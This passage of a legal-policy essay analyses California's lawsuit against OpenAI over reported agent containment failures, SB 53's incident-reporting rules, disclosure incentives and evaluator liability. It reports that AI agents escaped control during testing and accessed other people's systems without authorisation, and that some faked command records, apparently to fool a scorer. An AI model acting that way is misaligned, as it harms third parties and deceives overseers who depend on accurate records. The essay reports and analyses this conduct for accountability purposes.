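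The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is unfair competition, which includes the allegedly misleading statements and the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone, so the state could lose on the misleading statements and still win on nuisance.

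The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) mentions monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls the money damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties and equitable relief.

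OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted exactly 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 together. To get a penalty that OpenAI would notice, the state would need to count a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement.

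California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. KPBS reports an allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Companies may lawfully object to parts of a subpoena, so an incomplete answer does not prove obstruction. The letters between OpenAI and the Attorney General's office would show which requests the company refused and why.

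OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out his company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General. His reply doesn't address the claim about misleading assurances. Even if other companies' failures show that the problem is hard, they don't show that OpenAI described its precautions accurately.

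The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state may still be relying on SB 53, because a violation of it could be part of the claim that OpenAI's practices were "unlawful". But the $2,500 penalty suggests that SB 53 is not a separate claim, since that is the amount in the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The statutes listed under the complaint's first cause of action would give a definite answer.

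No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported in mid-November. A defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so a ruling on the merits by December 2026 would have been extraordinarily fast. Anyone who cites the allegations should describe them as untested.

California's misleading-statement claim may be harder to prove than similar claims about chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June for marketing ChatGPT as safe to customers while, the state alleges, it gave dangerous medical advice (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). California's claim concerns experiments that customers never saw, so OpenAI can argue that nobody chose ChatGPT because of how the company isolates its test servers. California's best evidence is probably any specific promise of constant oversight, because records can show whether anyone was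 watching, while words such as "robust" are much harder to disprove.

### What SB 53 reached in the Hugging Face incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

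This is mostly right but too simple. The definition in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

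Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or $1 billion of damage from the attack, so the first three parts do not seem to apply. The fourth part covers deception and requires no injury. It excludes only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill, but some agents faked records of commands, apparently to fool the scorer. It is unclear whether a scorer counts as "controls or monitoring" and whether the faked records showed a higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI had a reasonable argument that it owed no report, but the law did not clearly exempt it. Even a compulsory report would have been exempt from public records requests, so the public might have learned nothing from it.

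SB 53's other duties do not depend on that definition. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of that risk. OpenAI could have broken SB 53, whether or not the attack was reportable, if it failed to carry out monitoring that its framework promised or made a materially misleading statement about how it managed catastrophic risk. Lawmakers should still widen the definition to include any loss of control that reaches someone else's systems, so that developers must report such an attack even if nobody gets hurt.

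### Will developers say less?

The usual objection to punishing false statements is that companies will protect themselves by saying as little as possible. California's suit gives this some support. KPBS notes that the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and the figure of more than 80 losses of control came from the company. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a containment failure as of July. A lawyer at a company that disclosed less could easily conclude that silence was the better policy.

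The main reply is that developers must disclose some things. A large developer that leaves the required summaries out of its model report to avoid making a false statement still breaks California's law. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so a nervous developer can replace a detailed account with two vague sentences. Most incidents also fall outside the reporting duty, and the Hugging Face attack may have been one of them.

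Compulsory disclosure also faces a constitutional challenge. xAI is fighting AB 2013, a separate Californian law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to LawAI, xAI argues that the law forces it to give up trade secrets without compensation. LawAI expects the state to enforce AB 2013 through the Unfair Competition Law. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) reports that a district court refused to suspend the law and that the case is now before a federal appeal court, which is also considering compelled speech. A victory for xAI would not automatically strike down SB 53, but it would encourage developers to challenge that law.

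The objection is much weaker for statements about evaluations, because they are easy to make accurate. The developer could have written that "outside testers spent two days on a March checkpoint and found no significant risk; nobody outside the company tested the released version". That is only a sentence longer and removes most of the legal danger. A developer that would rather delete the claim than add these facts was using it to give a false impression, so readers lose little if it is deleted.

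The risk that companies will stay silent is greater for incidents, because outsiders may never discover an embarrassing failure that a company doesn't disclose. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring companies to report more incidents, so that candid companies are at no legal disadvantage to secretive ones. Prosecutors could also ask for lower penalties when a developer promptly corrects a false statement it discovered itself. They should not promise immunity, because a company could then publish a lie, benefit from it during a product launch and correct it a month later.

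### When the evaluator's report is false

An evaluator can also make false statements, for example by reporting tests it never ran. SB 53 would not apply, but general consumer law could. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to carry out. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. An AI evaluator that advertises annual reviews and skips them could face the same accusation.

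People who rely on a careless report may also be able to sue. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that *Good Housekeeping* magazine had endorsed with its seal. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although it had neither made nor sold the shoes. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that generally only the client can sue over a negligent financial audit, but outsiders can sue over a negligent misstatement if the auditor meant them to rely on it. An evaluator should therefore state in the report who may rely on it and for what purpose.

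Investors have stronger rights when a developer sells shares to the public. If an expert agrees to be named as the source of part of the registration document, investors can sue the expert over false statements in that part. The expert's main defence is that it investigated reasonably and believed what it wrote. An evaluator that had only two days to test an old checkpoint would struggle to show that its investigation was reasonable, and should refuse to be named.

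Failing to find a flaw is different from making a false statement. "We found no evidence of this ability in 60 tasks on the March checkpoint" remains true even if the model is later found to have the ability, whereas "the model is safe" does not. If evaluators with a few million dollars of income faced unlimited liability for honest mistakes, the best of them might leave the field, and the rest would fill their reports with disclaimers. A contract can reasonably cap liability for honest mistakes at the evaluator's insurance coverage. It should not cap liability for deliberate falsehoods, and California law generally voids clauses that excuse people from their own fraud.

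A developer that turns an honest report into the invented sentence is responsible for that sentence. But readers will associate it with the testers, who may be the only outsiders who know what it leaves out. The testers' contract should let them publish a correction immediately, without the developer's approval.
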